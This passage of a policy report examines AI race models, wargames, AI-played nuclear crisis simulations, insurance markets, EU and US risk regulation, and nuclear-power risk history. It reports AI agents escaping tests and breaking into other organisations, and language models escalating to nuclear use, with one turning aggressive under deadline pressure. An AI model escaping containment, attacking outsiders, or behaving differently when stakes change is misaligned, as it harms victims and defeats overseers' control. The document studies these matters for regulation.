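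| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | None known | Own known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest case, but it is hard to maintain. Armstrong and colleagues thought it roughly described the situation in 2013, when teams knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores with many of their releases, which brings the industry closer to the case in which everyone knows everything.

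This matters for disclosure rules, because a law that makes developers publish their capability results also lets rivals see how close the race is, whereas a confidential report to a regulator does not. However, Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of their model. Merging teams usually reduces it too.

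The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity or the importance of skill among real developers. The model also leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Such teams would probably take even more risks than those in the tables, because risk rises with enmity throughout the range the model covers.

### When a safety rule helps

In that model, teams go straight to the equilibrium. In evolutionary models, developers instead copy whichever strategy has been earning more, which suits an industry where companies imitate successful rivals. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) used such a model, partly because data on the AI race are hard to obtain, and found that regulation helps only under some combinations of speed and risk.

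A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Two developers race for a prize worth 100. A developer that takes precautions needs ten years to finish, and one that skips them needs five. The fast developer loses everything with probability p, because its system fails disastrously. These are the average earnings per developer per year:

| Race | Careful developer | Fast developer |
|---|---|---|
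| Both careful | 5 | – |
| Both fast | – | 10 × (1 − p) |
| One of each | 0 | 20 × (1 − p) |

Two careful developers earn 10 a year between them, and two fast ones earn 20 × (1 − p), so a pair does better by being careful only if p is above 50 per cent. But each developer chooses separately. In an industry split evenly between the two strategies, careful developers average 2.5 a year and fast ones 15 × (1 − p), so caution spreads only if p is above 83 per cent.

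Between 50 and 83 per cent, developers skip precautions even though they would all gain if everyone took them, so a safety rule helps developers. Above 83 per cent, most developers would take precautions anyway, so a rule adds its own delays but little safety. Below 50 per cent, a rule prevents some disasters, but developers lose more from slower progress than they gain from the added safety.

If skipping precautions makes a developer k times as fast, the two boundaries are

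1 − 1/k and 1 − 1/(3k)

With a 25 per cent speed advantage (k = 1.25), a rule helps when p is between 20 and 73 per cent. With a fourfold advantage, the range narrows to between 75 and 92 per cent. These boundaries apply when the prize is near enough to dominate the developers' decisions. For more distant prizes, Han and colleagues found conditions in which society would gain from encouraging developers to take more risk.

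The 50 per cent figure arises because only the developers lose anything in this version of the model, so it does not show that regulators should tolerate that chance of disaster. Suppose each disaster also costs outsiders 1,000, or ten times the prize. Two fast developers then produce 20 × (1 − p) − 200p a year for society as a whole, which exceeds 10 only if p is below 4.5 per cent. Anyone who cites a race model as evidence of over-regulation should therefore check whether it counts harm to the public.

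A rule can also fail because it doesn't cover everyone. If two fast developers are racing and a rule binds only one of them, the other wins every race. It still finishes in five years with the same chance of disaster, so the rule makes no one safer.

### People playing companies and states

Players of the game Intelligence Rising can bargain, spy and break promises, all of which equations leave out. Usually eight to 12 people form four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years, and in it a team chooses two policy actions of any kind and decides how to divide its research effort. It can keep either decision secret.

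A facilitator then works out the results of all the moves at once, often with dice, taking into account each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. Research advances through a series of levels to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

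Gruetzemacher and colleagues identified twelve recurring patterns in the 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies told governments that safety was important but neglected it in their own research until late in the game. Governments used cyberattacks to steal research. In quite a few games, the side behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when they did, at least one usually cheated.

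No team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of the players knew about AI safety, so ignorance is a poor explanation. The facilitators did see players pause development before anyone reached the final level, and these pauses often prevented a catastrophe. This supports agreeing on limits well before a system is ready, as Koessler and colleagues recommended for risk thresholds.

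Some of the other patterns follow from the rules. The designers set up the game so that companies would outpace governments unless the governments acted early, and unsurprisingly, most governments fell behind. They also made AI advance faster than they expected it to. After a treaty, the facilitator could ask each team privately whether it wanted to comply or defect, which may have prompted players to consider cheating.

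The evidence also comes mainly from the memories of the facilitators, who helped to design the game and wrote the study. They filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games, and they describe most patterns with words such as "often" instead of counts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and also that they regularly exchanged lessons, so their impressions are not independent.

The study did not compare its human players with the officials and executives they represented. About half of the games took place in Britain, and the mostly Western players were less comfortable playing Chinese teams. The finding that China acted more consistently than the United States to reduce risk may therefore show only how these players imagine the Chinese government. The players' refusal to delay deployment is harder to dismiss, because they had the option and turned it down. Even so, players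 risk nothing by gambling with a fictional world, and they may want to see how the game ends.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Playing Intelligence Rising 43 times took almost 200 hours. Language models can play with far less human time, and they produce written reasons for their moves. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

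In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. An accident sometimes made a move more aggressive than the player had chosen, and only that player knew it was an accident.

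At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, once by choice and twice when an accident worsened an extreme move by GPT-5.2. Players could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to surrender, but no model chose one. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side backed down only a quarter of the time.

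Twelve of the games had a deadline. The table leaves out games in which a model played itself.

| Language model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games and kept losing. When a deadline made defeat final, it escalated sharply and usually won. Payne concludes that safety testers should vary the time pressure, since a model that seems cautious in one setting may be aggressive in another. This is sensible advice even though the evidence is weak. If deadlines made no difference, a gap as large as GPT-5.2's would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The games with deadlines also used different crises from those without, so some other difference between the crises may have caused the change.

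The rules may explain much of the escalation. In each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession would widen that gap and give the opponent more territory. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they could have learned that restraint lost them territory.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, report similar evidence from a small test. The two Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysts gave AI players a border crisis between two nuclear powers and let them set their own aims and write their own moves. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson don't claim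 to have found the cause, because they made only a few runs of each version and their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves.

The rules can't explain all of the escalation, however. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one of Payne's scenarios, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear threats and posturing. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash escalated much further in the same scenario. Differences between models under the same rules are therefore better evidence than the 95 per cent figure, which would probably change under different rules. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only the players' aims and the form of their moves.

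Payne compared the models' behaviour with theories of deterrence but not with human players in the same game. He cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Running the game more times would not reveal such a bias, because every copy of a model shares it. A model may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. League and Dawson ran Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened.

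A wargame for NATO defence attachés in November 2025 did more to check its AI player. ChatGPT played Russia against 15 attachés and senior officers in a crisis over a drilling platform near Svalbard. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the attachés and outside experts on Russia found its mix of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable action plausible. But the experts thought it too rational and measured, and it never made a direct nuclear threat. Its instructions included a penalty for escalation, whereas Payne's rules rewarded escalation with territory. The two games differed in many other ways, but both results are consistent with players following the incentives they are given.

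Expert approval is still a weak test, because a player can seem plausible without doing what the real government would do. However, the experts' review showed that the designers had described Russia's institutions but left out its leader's habits and appetite for risk, an omission they can correct before the next game.

### A market with AI insurance

Competition between developers also depends on their customers, who may hesitate to buy AI systems that could cause costly accidents. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which businesses could insure against losses from such accidents. A small language model made the decisions for 300 firms in 11 industries over 300 simulated days. The firms could buy from four AI vendors, each with a preset level of operational risk. Four private insurers and a backstop fund offered cover.

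To estimate the losses, the researchers had an AI agent carry out office tasks, such as tidying files and drafting emails, in a closed test environment, and converted its mistakes into costs for the firms. They then simulated the market in three pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair had the same starting conditions, but only one included insurance.

| Average result | Without insurance | With insurance |
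|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI at the end | 74.97% | 84.38% |
| Bankrupt firms | 4.33 | 1.33 |

When firms could buy insurance, total bankruptcies across three runs fell from 13 to 4, and firms ended with more capital. The bankruptcy comparison rests on a small number of events.

Yuan and colleagues checked their simulation more thoroughly than Payne did, but mainly against economic theory and known patterns in how technology spreads, not against decisions by real firms. Some of the checks were almost certain to pass. One tested whether firms consider only some of the available vendors, and found that every firm saw exactly three of the four, but the program never showed a firm more than three. The result confirms that the software works as intended, but not that real managers have such limited attention.

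The main gap for a regulator is that Yuan and colleagues held moral hazard constant. Moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care, is one of the main ways an insurance scheme could backfire. The vendors' risk levels were also preset, so the simulation can't show whether insurers would push vendors to make safer products.

Insurance also raised the number of firms using AI by about an eighth. If each of those firms posed the same danger to the public, total public risk would rise by the same proportion, even as the firms themselves became more secure. The simulation measures whether insurance protects businesses that buy AI, not whether it prevents catastrophes.

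### Checking simulated actors against the record

Many simulations with language models have been judged only on whether they seem plausible, including 15 of the 35 studies in a review cited by *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026). *GPS-BENCH* is a benchmark for automated policy analysis that scores predictions against what happened after real AI policies. It contains 1,233 laws, rules and other policy documents, and its main evaluation uses 679 cases that people labelled.

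An AI system receives a policy and information about the people and organisations the policy might affect, such as voting records, lobbying disclosures and company filings. It predicts whether the policy will pass, which of 34 kinds of actor it will affect, and whether each will gain or lose. One example is the October 2022 US restriction on exports of advanced chips to China, which also affected foreign toolmakers not named in the restriction's text. The researchers train the system on policies from before 2024 and test it on later ones.

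Some prediction methods used a single model that considered all the affected groups at once, while others used separate AI agents that represented the groups and could exchange messages before answering. The best predictions of who would gain or lose came from a model with additional training on the historical record, and splitting the work among agents did no better. A simulation can therefore look more like real politics, with agents that bargain and form alliances, without being more accurate.

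The agents may still help an analyst see how an alliance could form. Le and colleagues check the simulated alliances against commitments that real organisations made, so an analyst can reject any alliance that those commitments don't support.

This is a closer check against actual behaviour than any of the other simulations had, but it has limits. The benchmark scores only the direction of an effect, not its size. A language model's original training data may also have included the outcome of a policy, which the researchers can't fully prevent by withholding documents. And the record includes only policies whose effects people could observe, so it can't show whether the same methods would predict how rival developers behave in the last months of a race that has never happened.

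### What a policymaker can ask of each

| Kind of simulation | What its makers checked it against | What it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Race equations | Nothing outside the model | Which way incentives push, and when a rule backfires |
| Intelligence Rising | Facilitators' recollections | How players might evade a rule, but not how often |
| Nuclear crisis games | Theories of deterrence | Neither incentives nor rules for real developers |
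| Insurance market | Economic theory and patterns of adoption | Which way incentives push for firms that buy AI |
| GPS-Bench | Records of past policies | Neither directly, but it can show which prediction methods to trust |

The equations come first in this list mainly because anyone can change an assumption and see how the answer changes, rather than because of their realism. For example, including harm to outsiders cut the tolerable risk from 50 to 4.5 per cent. In a game between language models, changing the instructions may alter the result for reasons nobody can trace.

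The methods are also more useful together. Suppose a legislature wants developers to publish the results of their capability tests. The race model suggests that publication is most dangerous when the leading companies have similar capabilities, so the legislature might require confidential reports instead. Players in a game could then look for ways around the rule, such as moving research into a secret project. Researchers could repeat that game with language models under many versions of the rule, but they would first need to compare the models' results with those of human players in the same game.

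## What current law asks of risk models

A legislature could require developers to model the harm their systems might cause and set a limit on how much estimated harm is acceptable. The European Union loosely requires such modelling through a code of practice under its AI Act. California and New York ask for less analysis. None of them has set a limit on how likely a catastrophe may be, so each developer still decides that for itself.

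### The European sequence

The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most advanced general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the code, and signing it is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements some other way.

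Signatories go through six steps before they put a model on the market, and again if events undermine their earlier conclusions.

| Step | What the developer must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Consider four named risks and look for others | Which others count as systemic |
| Write scenarios | Describe how each risk could materialise | How many scenarios, and in how much detail |
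| Model | Trace the pathways to harm with state-of-the-art methods | Which methods |
| Estimate | Estimate the probability and severity of the harm | Whether to use numbers, words or both |
| Compare | Set measurable risk tiers and allow a safety margin | Where the tiers lie and how wide the margin is |
| Decide | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Whether it is acceptable |

The four named risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the modelling and estimation steps a major advance, because companies had typically only compared test results with capability thresholds.

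The estimate can be very vague, however. A company may give a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or simply call the risk "moderate". Two companies could both describe a severe cyberattack as "unlikely" when one means a chance of one in 20 and the other one in 1,000, and officials would not see the difference.

The estimate also only loosely constrains the release decision. A developer must define its tiers for the four named risks by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates to the definition. It could therefore estimate that a risk is moderate and release the model because a test score fell below the next tier. It must still take the estimate into account and explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. A company that followed Koessler and colleagues would explain this with a risk model that shows the expected harm at each tier, which the code allows but doesn't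 require.

Signatories must also forecast when one of their models will pass the highest tier that any has reached so far. They can give a date range or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and forecasts made jointly with other companies. These forecasts may prove to be the most useful numbers in the process, because officials can check them within a year or two, sooner than anyone could check an estimate of the annual risk of a biological attack.

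### What the AI Office can check

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Signatories send the Office their full safety framework within five business days of approving it, and a report on each model by the time they release it. The report contains the results of the risk modelling, the estimates, a detailed argument that the risk is acceptable and the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the Office can ask for more. The samples let an official see, for example, whether a model failed at a dangerous task or refused to try.

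The Office doesn't approve models in advance. A company may submit its report on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if it has sent a shorter interim version and the Office thinks it is acting in good faith. An official who finds a weak estimate will therefore often be arguing about a product that people already use, which Koessler and colleagues wanted to avoid by agreeing on limits early.

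The Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's market access, and fines can reach 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

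The AI Office has less capacity to check risk models than its powers suggest. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for 100 staff in the AI safety unit, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a panel of 60 independent scientists and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, support the staff. Campaigners and researchers still think the Office relies too much on what companies declare about themselves. In an open letter summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), they asked for the capacity to verify claims such as those about test results and computing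 power.

### The first enforcement test

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties.

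In October the Commission began looking into incidents in which AI agents had escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and broken into other organisations. On 6 November it sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and Virkkunen said the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

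These missing figures matter for modelling as well as enforcement. The number of escapes per test run would give loss-of-control models one of their few observed inputs. Signatories have agreed to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days of learning that their model was involved, and to follow up with the chain of events and the root cause. If companies miss incidents, the count will be too low, and a company with poor monitoring will look safer than one that watches its agents closely.

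In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a legal defence. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, and some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

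On that reading, officials can intervene in a dangerous test only after it has gone wrong. Signatories of the code have promised more, because it covers a model's whole life, including development before release. Bloomberg's sources also thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

### The EU's own risk models

The AI Office is also paying for its own risk models. In July 2025 it invited bids for €9 million of technical help in six parts, five of them on major kinds of systemic risk, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk.

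*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes the three-year project. The partners will hold workshops with the AI Office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds. They will then build tests to match the scenarios, try to get leading models to give dangerous help, design standard reporting procedures and brief the Commission on new developments. SaferAI, where Murray and colleagues work, contributes risk modelling. The Centre for the Governance of AI, where Righetti built his bioterrorism model, is a subcontractor for threat modelling. SecureBio, which is developing the biological tests, already had a similar contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026).

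This work could fill the gap that stopped Anterola and colleagues from proposing a biological threshold. In July 2026 they described the consortium's estimates as still in preparation. In its announcement, FAR.AI promises the models to the AI Office but does not commit to publishing them. Some secrecy is sensible because a detailed account of how an attack could succeed may help an attacker. But outsiders could at least see the ranges and the method without the attack pathways.

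The thresholds are meant to guide further work on evaluations, so they won't automatically bind companies. They could still gain some force through the code, which requires modelling and estimation methods that are at least state of the art. Once the Office has a good model of biological risk, it can ask a company why the company's model is less thorough. It could also put the company's test results into the Office's model and compare the resulting estimate with the company's.

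The Office would need to avoid relying on one school of thought. Several of the groups that supply its models have also published arguments about how regulators should use them. SaferAI helped to organise a letter urging the Commission to use its new powers early and actively. This does not make the groups' estimates wrong, but review by people outside these groups would make the estimates more convincing.

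### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 imposes its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework describing, among other things, how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of that risk. Every three months, by default, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

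California's statute doesn't prescribe what an assessment must contain. A developer could offer a probability, a test score or a written description, as long as it follows its own framework and makes no materially false or misleading statement about the risk. New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's approach closely. Both laws define how much damage counts as a catastrophe, but neither requires a numerical estimate of the risk or sets a common limit on how likely a catastrophe may be.

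California goes further than the EU on internal use. Its summary reports cover models that have not been released to customers, whereas the Commission official would apply the AI Act only after such a model had escaped. An agency that received these reports could ask about risky tests while they were still under way.

Illinois's SB 315 also addresses catastrophic risk. American proposals of this kind rely on some mix of published frameworks, disclosure and audits. An auditor can determine whether a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. But unless the law also sets a limit on risk, the auditor has no basis for finding that a company that kept its promises still accepted too much risk.

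### Compute as a stand-in for risk

Both the EU and the American states use the amount of computation that goes into training to decide which companies must comply with these rules. Companies that cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations have to assess how large the risk is, and the threshold itself is not a definite measure of danger.

A fixed limit covers more companies every year as training runs grow. Samwald and the other chairs assumed that about five to 15 companies would fall under the safety chapter when they drafted it. In the statement published with the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ (both 90 per cent ranges). On these forecasts, raising the European limit of 10²⁵ to the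 American limit of 10²⁶ would remove a little over half of the models.

That relief would be temporary. Training runs become ten times larger in about 20 months if they grow fourfold a year, or in about 40 months if they double each year. A smaller company that always uses a tenth as much computation as the leader would therefore stay exempt for about 20 or 40 months after the leader crosses any fixed limit.

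Regulators could instead tie the limit to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That number stays manageable, but the rule would stop covering older and smaller models even if they were as dangerous as ever, for example because they could still help a criminal with ransomware.

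The EU AI Act ties systemic risk to capabilities at the frontier, so a model can stop being classed as a systemic risk because its competitors improved. The accompanying code of practice also exempts a model from its security commitments if people can already download a more capable one. Protecting the weaker model may achieve little at that point, but the exemption means that one company's careless release lowers the standard for others.

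Training compute also doesn't reflect what happens after training, such as an attacker paying for more tokens to get further with the same model. The chairs want the Commission to consider capability as well as compute, and to give companies a quick way to contest the presumption. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study in a Commission series, proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks. A compute threshold would still be useful as a first filter, because nobody can test a model before it is trained.

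### Whether an estimate has changed a rule

None of the laws and company frameworks examined here provides a demonstrable case of a legislature or company moving a threshold because of a published risk estimate. Such cases should exist if risk models guide policy.

The chairs judged the EU's compute limit by how many models it covered, without referring to expected harm. New York lowered its casualty threshold in an amendment that brought the law closer to California's. In the months after Murray and colleagues published their nine models, OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't change their cyber thresholds, and Anthropic dropped its cyber category. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their biological safeguards as a precaution, without a numerical estimate. Even Anterola and colleagues chose a trigger that doesn't depend on their own calculation.

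The methods have had more influence than the numbers. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on risk thresholds with Koessler and Schuett, became a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the European code. The code required companies to model risks and justify their tiers, much as the paper had recommended, but left out any common limit. This suggests that the paper may have influenced the code but doesn't prove it, since many people contributed over several rounds of drafting. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in turn used the code as the main basis for a template that companies can adapt for their own frameworks.

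Incidents have had a more visible effect than either. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real organisations, the Commission asked the companies, among other things, how they had changed their risk assessments in response.

Estimates may also have changed decisions that outsiders can't see. Companies give the AI Office their full reports, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. They may remove commercially sensitive details from it. The Office could show whether estimates change decisions, without revealing secrets, by publishing each year how many companies delayed, restricted or modified a model because an estimate exceeded their own limit.

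### Who should set the acceptable level

Developers have a reasonable case for setting the level themselves. They know their models best, and they can revise a threshold within weeks of new evidence, while a legislature may need years. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss common risk tiers, and found that differences between companies had encouraged experimentation. An early legal limit might lock in a poor method. Current estimates are also so uncertain that a company just above the limit and one just below it might pose the same risk.

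However, the people who would suffer most from a catastrophe have no say in a company's threshold. A developer facing strong competition has a reason to leave harm to outsiders out of its calculations, and leaving it out made a large difference in the previous section's race model. The Oxford group also found that the variety of approaches makes it hard to see the overall risk or how much each developer contributes to it.

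The overall risk is a particular problem when each company sets its own limit. If ten developers each accept a 1 per cent annual chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the public faces a chance of

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

although every company has stayed within its limit. Only a public body is in a position to cap the total.

Enforcing such a cap would be difficult with today's models. To keep the total at 1 per cent, the regulator would have to hold each of the ten companies to about 0.1 per cent, which requires telling 0.1 per cent apart from 1 per cent. In the ransomware study, using simulated experts instead of human ones could by itself change the estimated increase in risk by more than a factor of ten.

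Much of the disagreement eases once estimating the risk is separated from deciding how much risk to accept. Developers' knowledge of their models is a good reason for them to produce the first estimate, with outsiders checking it, but it gives them no special authority to decide how many deaths or how much damage other people should tolerate. A government can make that decision even while the estimates are poor, and then require a wider safety margin where they are poorest.

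The EU could begin with a smaller change. The chairs recommended reviewing the code regularly, for example every two years, which would put the first review in 2027. In that review, the Commission could require companies to give numerical ranges for the four named risks, in the same units and for the same period. Officials could then add up the companies' estimates and, if one company accepts ten times as much risk as another, ask it why.

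## How risk models have fared in older fields

Regulators in other fields have used risk models for decades, and real disasters have since tested some of them. Nuclear power, hurricane insurance and pandemic planning show how much people can trust such models and what makes them trustworthy.

### Nuclear power

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the likelihood and consequences of a major reactor accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who met Rasmussen in March 1972, found the plan persuasive but wondered whether they dared attempt it. The study took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over as the American regulator,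 published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975.

Rasmussen's team used event trees to trace what could follow a mishap, such as a burst cooling pipe, depending on which safety systems worked. It used fault trees to estimate the probability that each system would fail. Engineers had data on pumps, valves and human mistakes, so they could estimate how often a whole cooling system would fail even though they had never seen one fail.

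Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and that the backup cooling has two pumps that each fail one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, and the core melts once in 10 million reactor-years. But if the pumps share a power supply that fails one time in 1,000, the core melts about once in 900,000 reactor-years. An analyst who overlooked the shared power supply would think the plant eleven times safer than it is.

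The team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. With 100 reactors running, it put the yearly chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people soon afterwards at one in a million, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. The team put the uncertainty at a factor of five either way on the probabilities and a factor of four on the consequences.

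American reactors of this type had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. From that record, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of about one in 200 of a meltdown in the next reactor-year. The study's estimate was a hundred times lower, so most of the reassurance came from the model rather than the operating record.

Three years later the NRC published an outside review, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). The reviewers thought the method sound but could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that the original team had "greatly understated" its uncertainty, partly because data were thin and partly because it had handled shared causes of failure badly. The team had also erred toward pessimism by giving operators no credit for improvising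 in an emergency. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a figure far below the upper limit set by operating experience.

In January 1979, the NRC accepted the criticisms in a statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The commission no longer regarded the study's overall estimate of accident risk as reliable. Staff could use the probabilities to compare designs or requirements, but not as the main basis for a decision.

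Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted. According to the NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the accident revived support for the method because Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as important causes of a meltdown. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect this finding.

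The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers more than its probabilities. The table compares the study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years with what happened. The two American totals are approximate, and the worldwide count covers core damage, a slightly broader category than melting.

| Record | Reactor-years | Accidents expected | Accidents observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, to March 1979 | 400 | 0.02 | 1 |
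| United States, to about 2020 | 4,000 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Worldwide, to the mid-2010s | 15,000 | 0.75 | 8 |

Over the longer American period, the study's estimate implies an 18 per cent chance of at least one meltdown, so a single accident is not very surprising. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a defence of the study that drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, argued that the results were too optimistic by a factor of four at most, and probably too pessimistic, and the American record is consistent with either view.

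The worldwide record is much worse. Even if the true rate were five times the estimate, at the edge of the stated range, the chance of eight or more accidents would be about 4 per cent. The comparison is not quite fair, because Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors and not the Soviet design that exploded at Chernobyl. One tsunami also caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so if the eight accidents include all three, there were only six separate events. That is still eight times the number expected from the American estimate.

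### Fixed rules alongside the estimates

Nuclear regulators have never relied on probabilities alone. Touzet and colleagues describe a second kind of analysis, called deterministic, in which a plant has to survive a fixed list of severe accidents, however unlikely they are. For instance, the operator must show that the emergency cooling would prevent core damage after a major pipe break, even if the worst single failure of a safety system happened at the same time.

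The two methods make up for each other's weaknesses. A fixed rule still protects people if the probabilities are wrong, but it is based on a list of possible accidents, and engineers can leave some out, such as the string of small faults and human errors at Three Mile Island. A probabilistic model covers thousands of such combinations and shows which ones deserve attention. The NRC now combines numerical estimates with engineering judgement. Its guidelines for new reactors call for core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years and a large release of radioactivity less than once in a million.

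Some manufacturers claim far lower accident rates. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, cites the physicist M. V. Ramana's criticism of an estimate of one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for a particular reactor design. The estimate may be right, but it rests entirely on the model. Four hundred such reactors would have to run for about 12,000 years without an accident before their record alone could support it with 95 per cent confidence.

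### Hurricanes and cyberattacks

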